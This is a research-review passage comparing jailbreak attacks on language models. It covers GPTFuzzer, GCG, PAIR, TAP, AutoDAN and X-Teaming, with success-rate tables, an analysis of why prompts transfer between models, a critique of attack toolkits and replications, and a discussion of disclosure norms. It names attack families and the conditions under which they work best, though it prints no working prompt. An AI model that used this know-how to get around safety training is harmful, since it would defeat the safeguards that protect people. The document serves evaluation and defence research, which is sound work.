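GPTFuzzer's 90% success rate on Claude 2 is surprisingly high. AutoDAN-Turbo reached at most 3% on that model, although StructuralSleight's best combination of disguises later reached 96%, so a high rate was possible. GPTFuzzer's judge was trained only on ChatGPT's responses, and the paper includes no separate check of its accuracy on Claude's. At least some of the transfer was real, though, because one template shown in the paper got answers from Claude 2, Bard, GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

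### What GPTFuzzer was compared with

GPTFuzzer beat every other method on every model in this test, but two of those methods were weak versions of the attacks they represented.

Yu and colleagues optimized four GCG strings in separate 500-step runs and joined them to make a fifth. They don't name the models they optimized the strings on, an important omission in a transfer test. They picked GCG's top-1 string by its loss, but GPTFuzzer's templates by measured success on three models. GCG's developers had already found that a low loss on the source model poorly predicts transfer.

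For the method labelled "Masterkey", ChatGPT rewrote the best human template five times, following an instruction from an early version of the MasterKey paper. The trained attacker model of that name wasn't used. The method's top-5 rate was below 20% on the Llama 2 models. In the MasterKey team's own tests, the trained model's prompts succeeded about two and a half times as often as GPT-3.5's, so Yu and colleagues' result is weak evidence of how well the real MasterKey transfers.

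The five best human-written templates were a fairer baseline, because Yu and colleagues also chose them by measured success. These templates came second on the commercial models, ahead of GCG, so some of GPTFuzzer's transfer probably came from its seeds, which people had shared online because they worked.

### GCG's claim and the failed replication

Zou and colleagues had made a similar claim for gradient suffixes earlier in 2023. They optimized two suffixes on two Vicuna models and a third on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models, using 25 prohibited requests. They then tested them on 388 other requests:

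| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four inputs with a suffix | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

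Suffixes clearly transferred to some models that Zou and colleagues had no access to. But the best-known figures come from the last row, which counts a request as answered if any of the four inputs worked. Each input also had eight chances to work on PaLM 2, so its 66% success rate counts a request as answered if any of up to 32 responses did so. No single suffix worked on more than 34.5% of requests to GPT-4.

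Later papers don't always mention this. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites GCG's transfer rates as over 45% on Claude 1 and GPT-4 and over 85% on GPT-3.5. These figures match the last row, but the paper presents them simply as the success rates of GCG's prompts.

Zou and colleagues also report success rates close to 100% on several open models, including Pythia-12B, which has no safety training. Asking Pythia to begin its response agreeably worked about as well as adding a suffix, so the Pythia result is not evidence that suffixes transfer.

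Transfer also got worse when the search ran for too long. In a run on four source models, success on other models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then fell, while the loss on the source models levelled off at a low value. Zou and colleagues suggest that the search overfitted, meaning that it fitted details of the source models that other models don't share. GPTFuzzer's GCG baseline used the full 500 steps, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

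Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested whether optimized strings transfer among 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. The paper's first version, from 2024, was titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. The results depended heavily on how developers had trained the models. Models trained on examples of good responses were highly susceptible to optimized strings, even though they refused plain harmful requests. Models trained on people's or other models' preferences between responses were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with strings optimized directly on them.

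That last finding is hard to reconcile with the original GCG results. Llama-2-7B-Chat had preference training, yet Zou and colleagues found a suffix for it that worked on 84% of new requests. Meade and colleagues, too, found that optimized strings can work on new requests. Most strings from the susceptible models did so in five domains, which means a string can transfer well between requests even if it transfers badly between models.

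Their study shows that success on GPT-3.5 is not enough reason to expect a suffix to work on a new model. The study covers different models, so it doesn't show that the GPT-3.5 figures were wrong.

### Transfer or a fresh search

High success rates on several models aren't always evidence of transfer, because many attacks, including PAIR and PAPILLON, search for new prompts on each model separately. Such results show that the method works on several models, but not that a prompt found on one model will work on another.

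*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, measures how well attacks generalize across models separately from how well they transfer from their source model to others. It lists CodeAttacker and ActorBreaker among the attacks that generalize best. In the transfer tests, the most successful attack, which it calls LLM-Adaptive, averaged a success rate of about 43% on models other than its source.

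PAPILLON reuses templates across questions, but it also rewrites them and makes further queries. It therefore doesn't test pure transfer, which would require using the old templates unchanged.

JADE comes closer to testing transfer between models, because Zhang and colleagues took questions that had worked on one model and gave them to the others in its group. Every model gave unsafe answers to at least 35% of them, although choosing questions that had already worked probably favoured easy ones. The test doesn't cover transfer to new requests, because each JADE question contains the prohibited request itself and has no reusable template.

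In TemplateFuzz, Shen and colleagues argue that attacks on chat formats generalize "with minimal adaptation" because many models use similar formats. But they kept fuzzing on each commercial model, so the high success rates there include any gains from searching on the target itself. To measure transfer, they would have had to test the formats found on open models, unchanged, on the commercial ones.

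### Newer versions and current models

Yu and colleagues measured how well old templates survive an update by trying the 77 human templates on two versions of ChatGPT from March and June 2023:

| | March version | June version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average templates that worked per question | 51.55 of 77 | 22.38 of 77 |
| Top-1 ASR | 100% | 99% |
| Questions answered with at least one template | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

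The chance that a randomly chosen template would work on a question fell from 67% to 29%. Seven templates lost more than 90 percentage points, while only nine did better on the new version, most of them slightly. But the best template worked almost as well after the update. A developer who checks only whether a few known templates have stopped working can easily miss one that still works.

There is less evidence on current systems, but it suggests that a toolkit that works very well on one leading model can fail on another released at about the same time. In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, most of the expert-guided attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, but none were universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

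Attacks may also transfer more easily from advanced models to weaker ones than the other way around. *SoK* warns that once attackers can use an advanced model to develop attacks, weaker models without comparable safeguards face a higher risk. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* considers whether defenders could use the same effect, since a prompt that works on a large model may also get an unsafe response from a small one. Its example is an AutoDAN prompt for Llama-3-70B that also worked on OPT-125M. This is weak evidence that the jailbreak itself transferred, because OPT-125M has no safety training, but a small model might still help detect jailbreak prompts.

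### Why the same prompt works on different models

One explanation is that a readable template could exploit behavior that all chat models learn, such as following instructions and staying in a role, while a gibberish suffix might exploit numerical details of one model. This is consistent with the overfitting in the GCG search and with human templates placing second in GPTFuzzer's test.

Other evidence fits less well. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) rates the transferability of handwritten attacks as low, that of token-level attacks, the family GCG belongs to, as moderate, and that of its own method as high. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that, in a model's internal representation, optimized strings lay close to the text they were meant to produce. The model may therefore treat the string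 as meaningful, and other models that represent it in a similar way could respond similarly. *SoK* attributes LLM-Adaptive's transfer to models' tendency to continue from an agreeable opening, which GCG also tries to trigger. Suffixes and templates may therefore exploit some of the same tendencies.

Another explanation is selection. Suppose that 10% of templates exploit a weakness common to all models, and that each of the rest has an independent 20% chance of working on any given model. A template that works on one source model has a 49% chance of working on a new one, and a template that works on three source models has a 95% chance. Whatever the common weakness is, selecting templates that work on several models filters out those that worked for reasons specific to one.

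The published tests don't show how much it helped to develop attacks on several models at once. GPTFuzzer's filter was weak, since a template needed only one success in 100 on each model to join the pool, and the paper didn't compare this with a search on a single model. Zou and colleagues got much better results on Claude 1 with the suffix from four models (37.6%) than with those from two (2.6%), but slightly worse results on GPT-4. With only three suffixes, some of these differences could be due to chance.

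The models' training data may matter too. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suggest this is one reason their suffixes transferred so well to GPT models. In their tests, suffixes from models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a range of other models. If the explanation is right, those suffixes should have done especially well on Claude, but an average can't show whether they did.

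### A test of shared representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, came closest to testing that explanation experimentally. They gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, ten times each. A prompt's strength on a model was its average score from a judge that rates responses for harm and usefulness.

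They then measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts closest to it inside each model. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

If 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Using harmless prompts keeps refusals from affecting the measure.

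A prompt's strength on one model was a better predictor of its success on another when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these (15 pairs), and three were versions of Llama. Models from the same family share training data, training methods and representations, so the correlation alone can't show which of these causes transfer.

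Angell and colleagues therefore made unrelated models more alike. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained a student model on a teacher's responses to 52,000 harmless requests, much as Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT. They added the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it wouldn't lose its safety training. The largest rise in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59.

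After training, strong jailbreaks for the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. GCG suffixes optimized on the trained students also transferred better than those optimized on the original students. The students had never seen the teacher's responses to harmful requests, so they couldn't have copied its weaknesses from such examples.

This is good evidence that learning from another model's outputs can increase transfer, but it's less clear that the similarity in representations is responsible. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, and the gains in transfer didn't follow the same curve. The extra refusal training could also have made the student harder to jailbreak, so that only stronger prompts succeeded on it, and those might work better on any model. Testing the same prompts on a third, unrelated model would help settle this. If their success rate rose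 as much there as on the teacher, the student's resemblance to its teacher wouldn't be the reason.

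## Shared toolkits and side-by-side tests

PAIR got answers from GPT-4 on about half of the questions its developers tried. Other groups have run the same attack on GPT-4, with very different results. Two of them built their tests for comparing attacks. HarmBench (2024) is a set of questions with its own attacks and judge, and Goel and colleagues reprint its results. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *EasyJailbreak*, present a toolkit that runs many attacks in one program. (They are not the Zhou and colleagues who studied coverage.)

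| Who ran PAIR on GPT-4 | Success rate | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mehrotra and colleagues, for TAP | 60% | 50 |
| Chao and colleagues, the original | About 50% | 100 |
| HarmBench | 38.5% | 200 |
| Zhou and colleagues, for EasyJailbreak | 20% | AdvBench |
| Gong and colleagues, for PAPILLON | 12% | Apparently 50 |

The questions, the judge and the attacker model probably all contributed to the differences between these results, but the percentages alone don't show how much. HarmBench and EasyJailbreak both used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so a change in the model can't explain the gap between them. The query budget doesn't explain the lowest figure either, since Gong and colleagues allowed 100 queries per question and Mehrotra and colleagues apparently only 60.

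Any of these differences can change how the attacks rank. When Yu and colleagues switched to harder questions, the best human-written template's score on ChatGPT fell from 99% to 0%. AutoDAN's success on Llama 2 depended on whether the model had a robust system prompt.

The measured success rate depends just as much on the judge. In *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) scored the same responses with a judge that looks for refusal phrases and with three language models. The phrase judge gave much higher success rates, and its agreement with the models was little better than chance (kappa between 0.07 and 0.13). *JailbreakEval* (2024) argues that no single automatic judge fits every context.

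### EasyJailbreak's four parts

EasyJailbreak came from Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou and colleagues wanted to spare researchers from rewriting each other's attacks, so they divided every attack into four parts that a user can swap:

| Part | What it does | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selector | Picks which candidates to work on | Tree search over templates | None | Takes the lowest loss |
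| Mutator | Changes a candidate | Has a language model rewrite it | Revises it in light of earlier attempts | Swaps tokens using gradients |
| Constraint | Drops candidates likely to fail | None | None | None |
| Evaluator | Decides whether the attack worked | Trained classifier | Score from a language model | Checks for the target opening |

The scheme makes some family relationships easy to see. TAP, for example, has a selector and a constraint, and PAIR has neither.

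It fits other attacks less well. The paper's table lists no selector for AutoDAN, although choosing parents by fitness is central to a genetic algorithm. Its list of GPTFuzzer's mutators includes translation and a change of style, which are not among the five that Yu and colleagues described, and omits one of the five, which generates a similar template. This may only be a mistake in the table, but if the code uses the same list, the toolkit runs a different fuzzer from the one in the original paper.

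Two attacks can also look alike in the common form but differ greatly in the computation and model access they need. The form doesn't record whether an attack requires white-box access, and one use of a mutator can mean either a single call to a rewriting model or a calculation over a whole vocabulary.

### The ten-model test

Zhou and colleagues ran 11 attacks on ten models from 2023 and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the results. The abstract gives an average success rate of 60%, but the results section and table give 63%, which matches the average of the individual attacks. These are the results for the main search methods on five of the models:

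| Target model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | GPTFuzzer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46% | 51% | 27% | 31% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 46% | 72% | 13% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 45% | 19% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Average, all ten models | 47% | 75% | 63% | 65% |

On average, GPTFuzzer came out slightly ahead of PAIR and well ahead of GCG, but the order varied by model. The four methods performed equally on Vicuna, GCG beat GPTFuzzer on both Llama 2 models, and only PAIR worked more than occasionally on GPT-4. GCG and AutoDAN can't run directly on the two GPT models, so their results there must come from prompts found on another model.

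The test didn't give the attacks equal budgets, because each kept the settings from its own paper. The five optimisation methods (these four and ReNeLLM) took 764 hours on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while a handwritten prompt needs no search. Each attack also used its own evaluator during the search, and the shared judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was used only at the end. An attack with a lenient evaluator could therefore stop early on a response that GPT-4 Turbo later rejected.

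Zhou and colleagues report that the two closed models were safer than the open ones, with average attack success rates of 45% and 66%. But the two Llama 2 models, which are open, averaged 34%, about the same as GPT-4, while GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 57%. A model's training seems to have mattered more than whether its weights were public.

### Later toolkits

EasyJailbreak seems to have grown little since 2024. It launched with 12 attacks, and toolkit comparisons from 2025 and 2026 list 12 and 11 respectively, though those counts may come from the original paper. Chinese groups have meanwhile built larger toolkits. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and another, PandaGuard, comes from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' BrainCog Lab.

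| Toolkit | Attacks | Scope | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EasyJailbreak | 12 | Text, single messages | Building attacks from shared parts |
| PandaGuard | 19 | Text | Testing attacks against 12 defences |
| OpenRT | 37 | Text and images, conversations, groups of agents | Running many attacks in parallel |
| HarmBench | 18 | Text, single messages | Comparing attacks with shared questions and a shared judge |
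| JailbreakBench | 4 | Text, single messages | Storing jailbreak prompts, with 100 test questions |
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | 9 | Text, single messages and conversations | Finding security risks in AI systems |

The counts for the last three are from Wang and colleagues, who included only methods from peer-reviewed papers and counted variants of a method as one, so a toolkit may offer more methods than its count. They also rated the ten toolkits in their comparison for ease of setup and extension, and only OpenRT received the top mark in either category. They considered a toolkit easy to set up if users could configure it through a simple text format. PandaGuard also has this feature, but it is not among the ten.

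Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard mostly scans for vulnerabilities other than jailbreaks, so it suits a company's security team better than a researcher comparing attacks. PandaGuard suits both to some degree, because an operator can also use it to serve a model with a defence already in place.

*A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (2024) had already tested how well attacks work on open and closed models and how well defences stop them. PandaGuard ran such tests on a much larger scale, with 49 models, 100 questions from JailbreakBench and over 3 billion tokens. Defences typically lowered attack success rates by a third to a half. Some also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%, and others used up to five times as many tokens.

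The attacks did much worse in this benchmark than in EasyJailbreak's. The best, a random search, averaged 24%, followed by a handwritten template at 15% and a simple rewording at 13%. PAIR must therefore have averaged 13% or less, compared with 63% in EasyJailbreak. Many of the models tested were newer. Shen and colleagues also had the small Llama-3.1-8B write all the prompts and counted only responses that the judge scored 10 out of 10. Using the same small model for every attack is fair in one sense, but it disadvantages attacks that need a capable model to write their prompts. The benchmark can't show how fuzzing compares, because none of its named attacks is a template fuzzer.

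### HarmBench, with the fuzzers added

HarmBench's original comparison doesn't include GPTFuzzer either. These are some of its results for 200 questions, as Goel and colleagues reprint them:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking directly | 83.0% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 83.4% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| GCG, transferred | 78.6% | 55.8% | 14.0% | 21.0% |
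| PAIR | 70.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 46.7% | 43.7% | 41.7% |
| TAP, transferred | 88.4% | 60.3% | 66.8% | 81.9% |

The first row is a useful check that many papers leave out. Zephyr, an open model, answered 83% of the questions without any attack, so PAIR's 70% is worse than doing nothing. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, handwritten jailbreaks also did worse than plain questions, although the best human template had worked 99% of the time on earlier versions. (The 2.7% may be an average over many templates, which would explain part of the difference.)

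GPTFuzzer scored 58% on GPT-4 Turbo when Goel and colleagues reran it with the same questions and HarmBench's judge. That would put it above PAIR and ordinary TAP but below the transferred TAP prompts. The comparison is rough because the attacks had different query budgets and may have been run on different versions of the model. With the same budget, TurboFuzzLLM scored 100% on "GPT-4 Turbo" in one of the paper's tables and 97% on the November 2023 version in another.

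HarmBench also includes R2D2, a model that its developers trained to resist GCG. Two variants of GCG scored 0.5% or less on it, and AutoDAN scored 10.5%. But PAIR scored 57.5%, TAP 76.5% and TurboFuzzLLM 99.5%. Training a model against one kind of attack can thus change how attacks rank without making the model safe.

### The newest comparison

OpenRT provides the most recent test that includes both a template fuzzer and attacker models. Wang and colleagues ran it on 20 models from 2025 or earlier, using HarmBench's questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the prompts for all the attacks. GPT-4o mini scored the responses, and only the top score, 5, counted as a success. In X-Teaming, shown in the last column, several language models plan and carry out a conversation with the target. The averages are calculated from the results for individual models.

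| Target model | GPTFuzzer | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | X-Teaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 1.5% | 13% | 8% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8% | 72.5% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 2% | 38.5% | 11% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 9.5% | 3% | 50% | 52.5% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 51% | 22.5% | 74.5% | 49.5% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.5% | 44% | 93% | 80.5% | 99% |
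| Mistral Large 3 | 97.5% | 28.5% | 78% | 74.5% | 91% |
| Average, all 20 models | 61% | 30% | 76% | 57% | 89% |

GPTFuzzer did well for a tool from 2023. Its average was the sixth highest of the 26 text attacks, just behind PAIR's, but its results varied widely between models. It beat PAIR on nine models, jailbreaking each on at least 78% of questions, and trailed PAIR on the other 11, by as much as 71 points. GPTFuzzer ranked third on Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and tied for 18th on GPT-5.2.

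One explanation, suggested by Wang and colleagues, is that leading developers have trained their models to refuse anything resembling the well-known templates. GPTFuzzer starts from those templates, while PAIR writes a new prompt for each question. However, a model's resistance to one attack is a poor guide to its resistance to another. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5.1 against PAIR but slightly worse against GPTFuzzer.

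GPTFuzzer also used more tokens than any other attack on GPT-5.2. It took 9.4 million tokens and 9,705 calls to get about 22 successes, while X-Teaming succeeded on about 151 questions with roughly a third of the tokens or less.

OpenRT's experiments don't show how fuzzing compares with gradient methods. The toolkit includes GCG, a gradient method, but the experiments were black-box only and produced no results for it. They did include AutoDAN, whose original fitness score needs probabilities that the experiments didn't use. The version tested must have used something else, so its 30% result is weak evidence about the original.

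Another result suggests that the toolkit's version of an attack doesn't always work properly. AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 9% and scored zero on Llama 4 Scout, where GPTFuzzer reached 97.5%. AutoDAN-Turbo's developers had reported 57.7% on an earlier set of models, and a later AutoDAN attack by two of them averaged 87% in the same OpenRT test. One possible explanation for the low scores is a missing or poorly built strategy library.

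### How the order changes within one paper

Even with the same target, questions and judge, the winner can depend on how the researchers count. Shen and colleagues, in the TemplateFuzz paper, ran the two template fuzzers on Llama-2-7B:

| Measure | GPTFuzzer | TurboFuzzLLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best template, 520 questions | 41.7% | 58.7% |
| Best five templates, 520 questions | 72.1% | 65.5% |
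| One question at a time, up to 50 queries | 8 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| One question at a time, up to 100 queries | 15 of 50 | 33 of 50 |

TurboFuzzLLM found the better single template, but GPTFuzzer's best five together worked on more questions. GPTFuzzer would have looked stronger in a paper that reported only top-5 ASR.

The same paper has a cleaner comparison between fuzzing and genetic search. Shen and colleagues replaced TemplateFuzz's search with a genetic algorithm and kept the rest of the tool, including the mutation rules and judge. Top-1 ASR fell from 96% to 83%, while random choices reached 74%. The test covers one model and one tool, but it avoids most of the problems of comparing whole attacks because only the search changed.

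Results also seem to depend on who runs the comparison. CodeChameleon had the highest average in EasyJailbreak's test, at 80%, and six of its nine developers also worked on EasyJailbreak. EvoSynth had the highest average in OpenRT's test, at 99%, and seven of its eight developers worked on OpenRT. TurboFuzzLLM, PAPILLON and TemplateFuzz likewise had the highest averages in their own papers. This could happen without any dishonesty, since people know how to tune their own attack and have less reason to spend weeks on a rival's. PandaGuard is an exception, because an outside group developed the random search attack that ranked first in its test.

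### Have other groups reproduced the original figures?

Llama-2-7B-Chat is the best place to look, because its published weights don't change between studies. Several groups have rerun the main attacks on it:

| Attack | Original paper | EasyJailbreak | Another group's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 84% | 46% | 43% (AutoDAN's developers) |
| AutoDAN | 66% | 51% | 31% (Semantic Mirror Jailbreak, without the word level) |
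| GPTFuzzer, top-1 in the original | 60% | 31% | 42% (TemplateFuzz, top-1) |
| PAIR | 4% | 27% | 0% (TAP's developers) |

Other groups got lower figures than the original ones for the first three attacks, sometimes by half. For PAIR, some of their figures were higher and some were lower. None of the tests repeats the original questions, settings and judge together, so the lower figures are not strictly failed replications.

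TemplateFuzz tested GPTFuzzer with about as many queries as the original run (52,000 versus 50,000), but it tried 100 templates on 520 questions, while the original run tried 500 templates on 100 questions. The original run therefore had five times as many chances to find a good template, which alone could account for much of the 18-point difference.

Shen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Chat instead of ChatGPT to rewrite prompts for GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM, and say they validated the change by reproducing results from the original papers. They make this claim in a single sentence in a discussion of possible errors, so it is weaker evidence than a published table would be.

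Zhou and colleagues independently tested GPTFuzzer's trained judge on 400 human-labelled responses. It was 90.5% accurate, compared with 96.2% in the original paper, and its false positive rate was 3.9% instead of 2.7%. The judge still performed reasonably well on new responses, but its overall error rate was more than twice as high.

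## How security conferences shape the research

Deng and colleagues presented MasterKey at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2024, and Yu and colleagues presented the later version of GPTFuzzer at USENIX Security that August. These are two of the four leading conferences in computer security, along with the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS). Researchers' careers depend heavily on publishing at these four, so reviewers' expectations affect which models a team attacks, what it releases and whom it warns first.

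### What the security conferences ask for

The NDSS Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) set these rules for 2027:

| | NDSS | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | A clear relation to real systems | Relevance to systems security | A clear application to security or privacy |
| Telling developers | For high-impact flaws, report them or discuss a plan | No fixed deadline | Required by the rebuttal deadline, with rare exceptions |
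| Code and data | Release strongly encouraged | Release required where possible | Release strongly encouraged |
| Ethics | Optional section | Strongly encouraged appendix | Required entry on the submission form |

NDSS may reject a paper without review if its main contribution is to AI rather than security. USENIX has a similar rule, but its list of welcome topics includes jailbreaks. USENIX also requires machine learning papers to include a threat model that states who the attacker is, which parts of the system they can reach, and how general and practical the attack is.

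Attacking a commercial product is the easiest way to show that an attack is practical, though security conferences don't require it. Deng and colleagues tested MasterKey only on commercial chatbots. Nobody can repeat those tests, even with the code, because the companies have since replaced the models.

A threat model can also expose a weak claim. TemplateFuzz's main test, for example, assumes an attacker who could retrain the model instead. A reviewer who applied the USENIX rule strictly would give more weight to the small commercial-model test, which had no baselines.

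The rules on baselines are looser. USENIX requires authors to discuss all the related work they know of, much less demanding than rerunning rival attacks with the same budget and judge. That may be one reason so many tools get the best results in their own papers.

Conference ethics rules have changed quickly. According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), USENIX Security required every 2026 submission to include an analysis based on stakeholders, or everyone the research might affect. The 2027 call makes the ethics appendix voluntary, but reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The 2026 CCS paper template has sections on ethics and open science, and states that approval from an institutional ethics board isn't always enough.

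That warning is relevant to jailbreak papers. Yu and colleagues consulted such a board in 2023, and it replied that they didn't need its approval because the study had no human subjects. The reply didn't settle whether publishing the tool could harm people.

### Software engineering and machine learning

Papers at ICSE and FSE, the main software-engineering conferences, follow different conventions from those at security conferences. They usually pose numbered research questions, answer each with an experiment and list "threats to validity", the reasons why the results might be wrong or might not apply elsewhere. TemplateFuzz follows this pattern. Shen and colleagues ask how well the attack works, whether the responses remain useful, and how much the mutation rules, the search and the judge each contribute. Their threats to validity include future model updates and mistakes in their own code,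 which two of them checked independently.

This format encourages experiments that a security demonstration doesn't need. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, but to show that a search method is good, a team has to swap it for another and keep everything else the same, as Shen and colleagues did when they tried a genetic algorithm in TemplateFuzz.

Software testers also care about test adequacy, or whether a set of tests has exercised enough of a system to justify stopping. TemplateFuzz reports how often it got an answer, but it doesn't measure adequacy, so its results don't show how many kinds of weakness it never tried. The two traditions overlap, since the MasterKey and GPTFuzzer papers also pose research questions.

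Machine-learning researchers tend to compare methods on shared benchmarks. In *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) noted that most attacks largely succeed in their original settings but differ greatly in fluency and in how much computation they need. They therefore proposed limits on both. They measured fluency as perplexity, based on how often short token sequences occur in a trillion tokens of text, and computation as the total number of arithmetic operations.

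Such limits would make attacks much easier to compare, but they don't show whether a real attacker would use any of the attacks. A USENIX threat model describes a plausible attacker, but two papers can describe different attackers, which can make their success rates impossible to compare.

### What the teams released

All three teams say they told developers about their findings, but they released different material:

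| Tool | Released | Held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MasterKey | The 85 prompts collected from earlier sources, and the test questions | The complete jailbreak dataset |
| GPTFuzzer | Code and models | New templates, except to people with verified educational email addresses |
| TemplateFuzz | Source code and evaluation scripts | "Jailbreak-inducing outputs", probably the successful formats |

Deng and colleagues wrote that they would withhold the dataset until the issues were "properly addressed". They didn't define the phrase, and it is hard to see what would meet that condition, since training against known prompts can leave close variants working.

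Yu and colleagues argued that GPTFuzzer added little harm because human-written templates were already effective. This was reasonable for ChatGPT in 2023, when the best human template almost always worked. It is much less convincing for Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the fuzzer's best template worked three times as often as the best human one. The case for using the tool depends on that improvement, so it's odd to dismiss it when discussing harm.

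Withholding the templates probably did little to stop a capable attacker. The code was public, and the human-written templates it started from came from a public website. The paper also prints a template that worked on four commercial models.

Restricting access to the jailbreak templates would have been a bigger obstacle for people who can paste text into a chatbot but can't set up a fuzzer. It may also have kept the templates useful for testing a little longer, because developers couldn't collect them from a public file and train models to refuse them.

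Requiring an educational email address for access to the templates made the results harder to check, since other researchers need the same templates to repeat the transfer test. It is also a poor test of who should have access, because a first-year student has such an address and a safety engineer at a small AI company may not.

Under USENIX's current policy, authors can withhold material from the public because of "adversarial risk", but USENIX asks them to share it with reviewers in confidence if at all possible. The previous year, USENIX warned that it would reject papers whose authors withheld material without a satisfactory reason.

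This would let reviewers check a set of templates without publishing them. It would still leave the harder decision of what to do about the fuzzer that generates them. Published templates become less useful as developers train against them, but a published fuzzer can produce replacements. That makes the fuzzer more useful both to attackers and to developers who want to test each new version of a model.

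### Why vulnerability disclosure fits poorly

People who find an ordinary software bug usually tell the vendor privately and give it time to release a fix. A public notice then lists the affected versions and the first fixed version. This process is hard to apply to jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks often have no single fix. Yu and colleagues considered blocking known templates, but thought that no list would ever be complete and that blocking might also stop legitimate prompts. Training the model against known templates is expensive and can't cover those that nobody has found yet.

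It is also hard to say when a developer has fixed the flaw. ChatGPT's June 2023 update, for example, made most human-written templates much less effective but barely affected the best one, so a notice listing the June version as either fixed or unchanged would have been inaccurate.

There is also no agreed scale of severity. A 60% success rate doesn't measure whether the answers would help anyone do harm, and another judge might put the figure at 40%. FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak is more useful for setting priorities, but an attack that falls just short of it could be equally dangerous.

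Shen and colleagues gave Meta and Alibaba Cloud three months' notice, which could help with future models. But because Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 are open models, neither company can change the copies people have already downloaded.

Disclosing a jailbreak also protects different people than disclosing an ordinary software vulnerability. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expects researchers to protect the "affected users" of a vulnerable system, but with a jailbreak the user is often the attacker, and the people at risk may never have used the chatbot.

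IEEE S&P also lets authors post a preprint during review, but the deadline for telling developers about an attack comes later, at the rebuttal stage. A team could therefore follow the rules and still publish an attack before the developer hears of it. If the attack works on many companies' models, the team also has to decide which companies to tell. Yu and colleagues contacted the organisations behind the large closed models they had tested, but a transferable template may work on systems they never tried.

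Bounties avoid some of these problems. A developer can define a successful attack in advance, such as one prompt that gets answers to a fixed list of questions, and pay for it before anyone has a fix. But the developer chooses the definition, so researchers may have nowhere to report a serious weakness that falls outside it.

### Whether new attack papers are worth writing

Javier Rando, a machine-learning security researcher, argues in *do not write jailbreak papers* (ICLR Blogposts) that most jailbreak papers no longer add much. He compares the field to research on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for small gains in accuracy. He argues that another fictional scenario or cipher isn't a discovery, because everyone knows that role-play and encodings can jailbreak models. He also doesn't count a small change that revives an attack after a developer has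 patched it, because researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

He would rather see attacks on new kinds of systems or on defences that people claim are robust. He also points out that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors.

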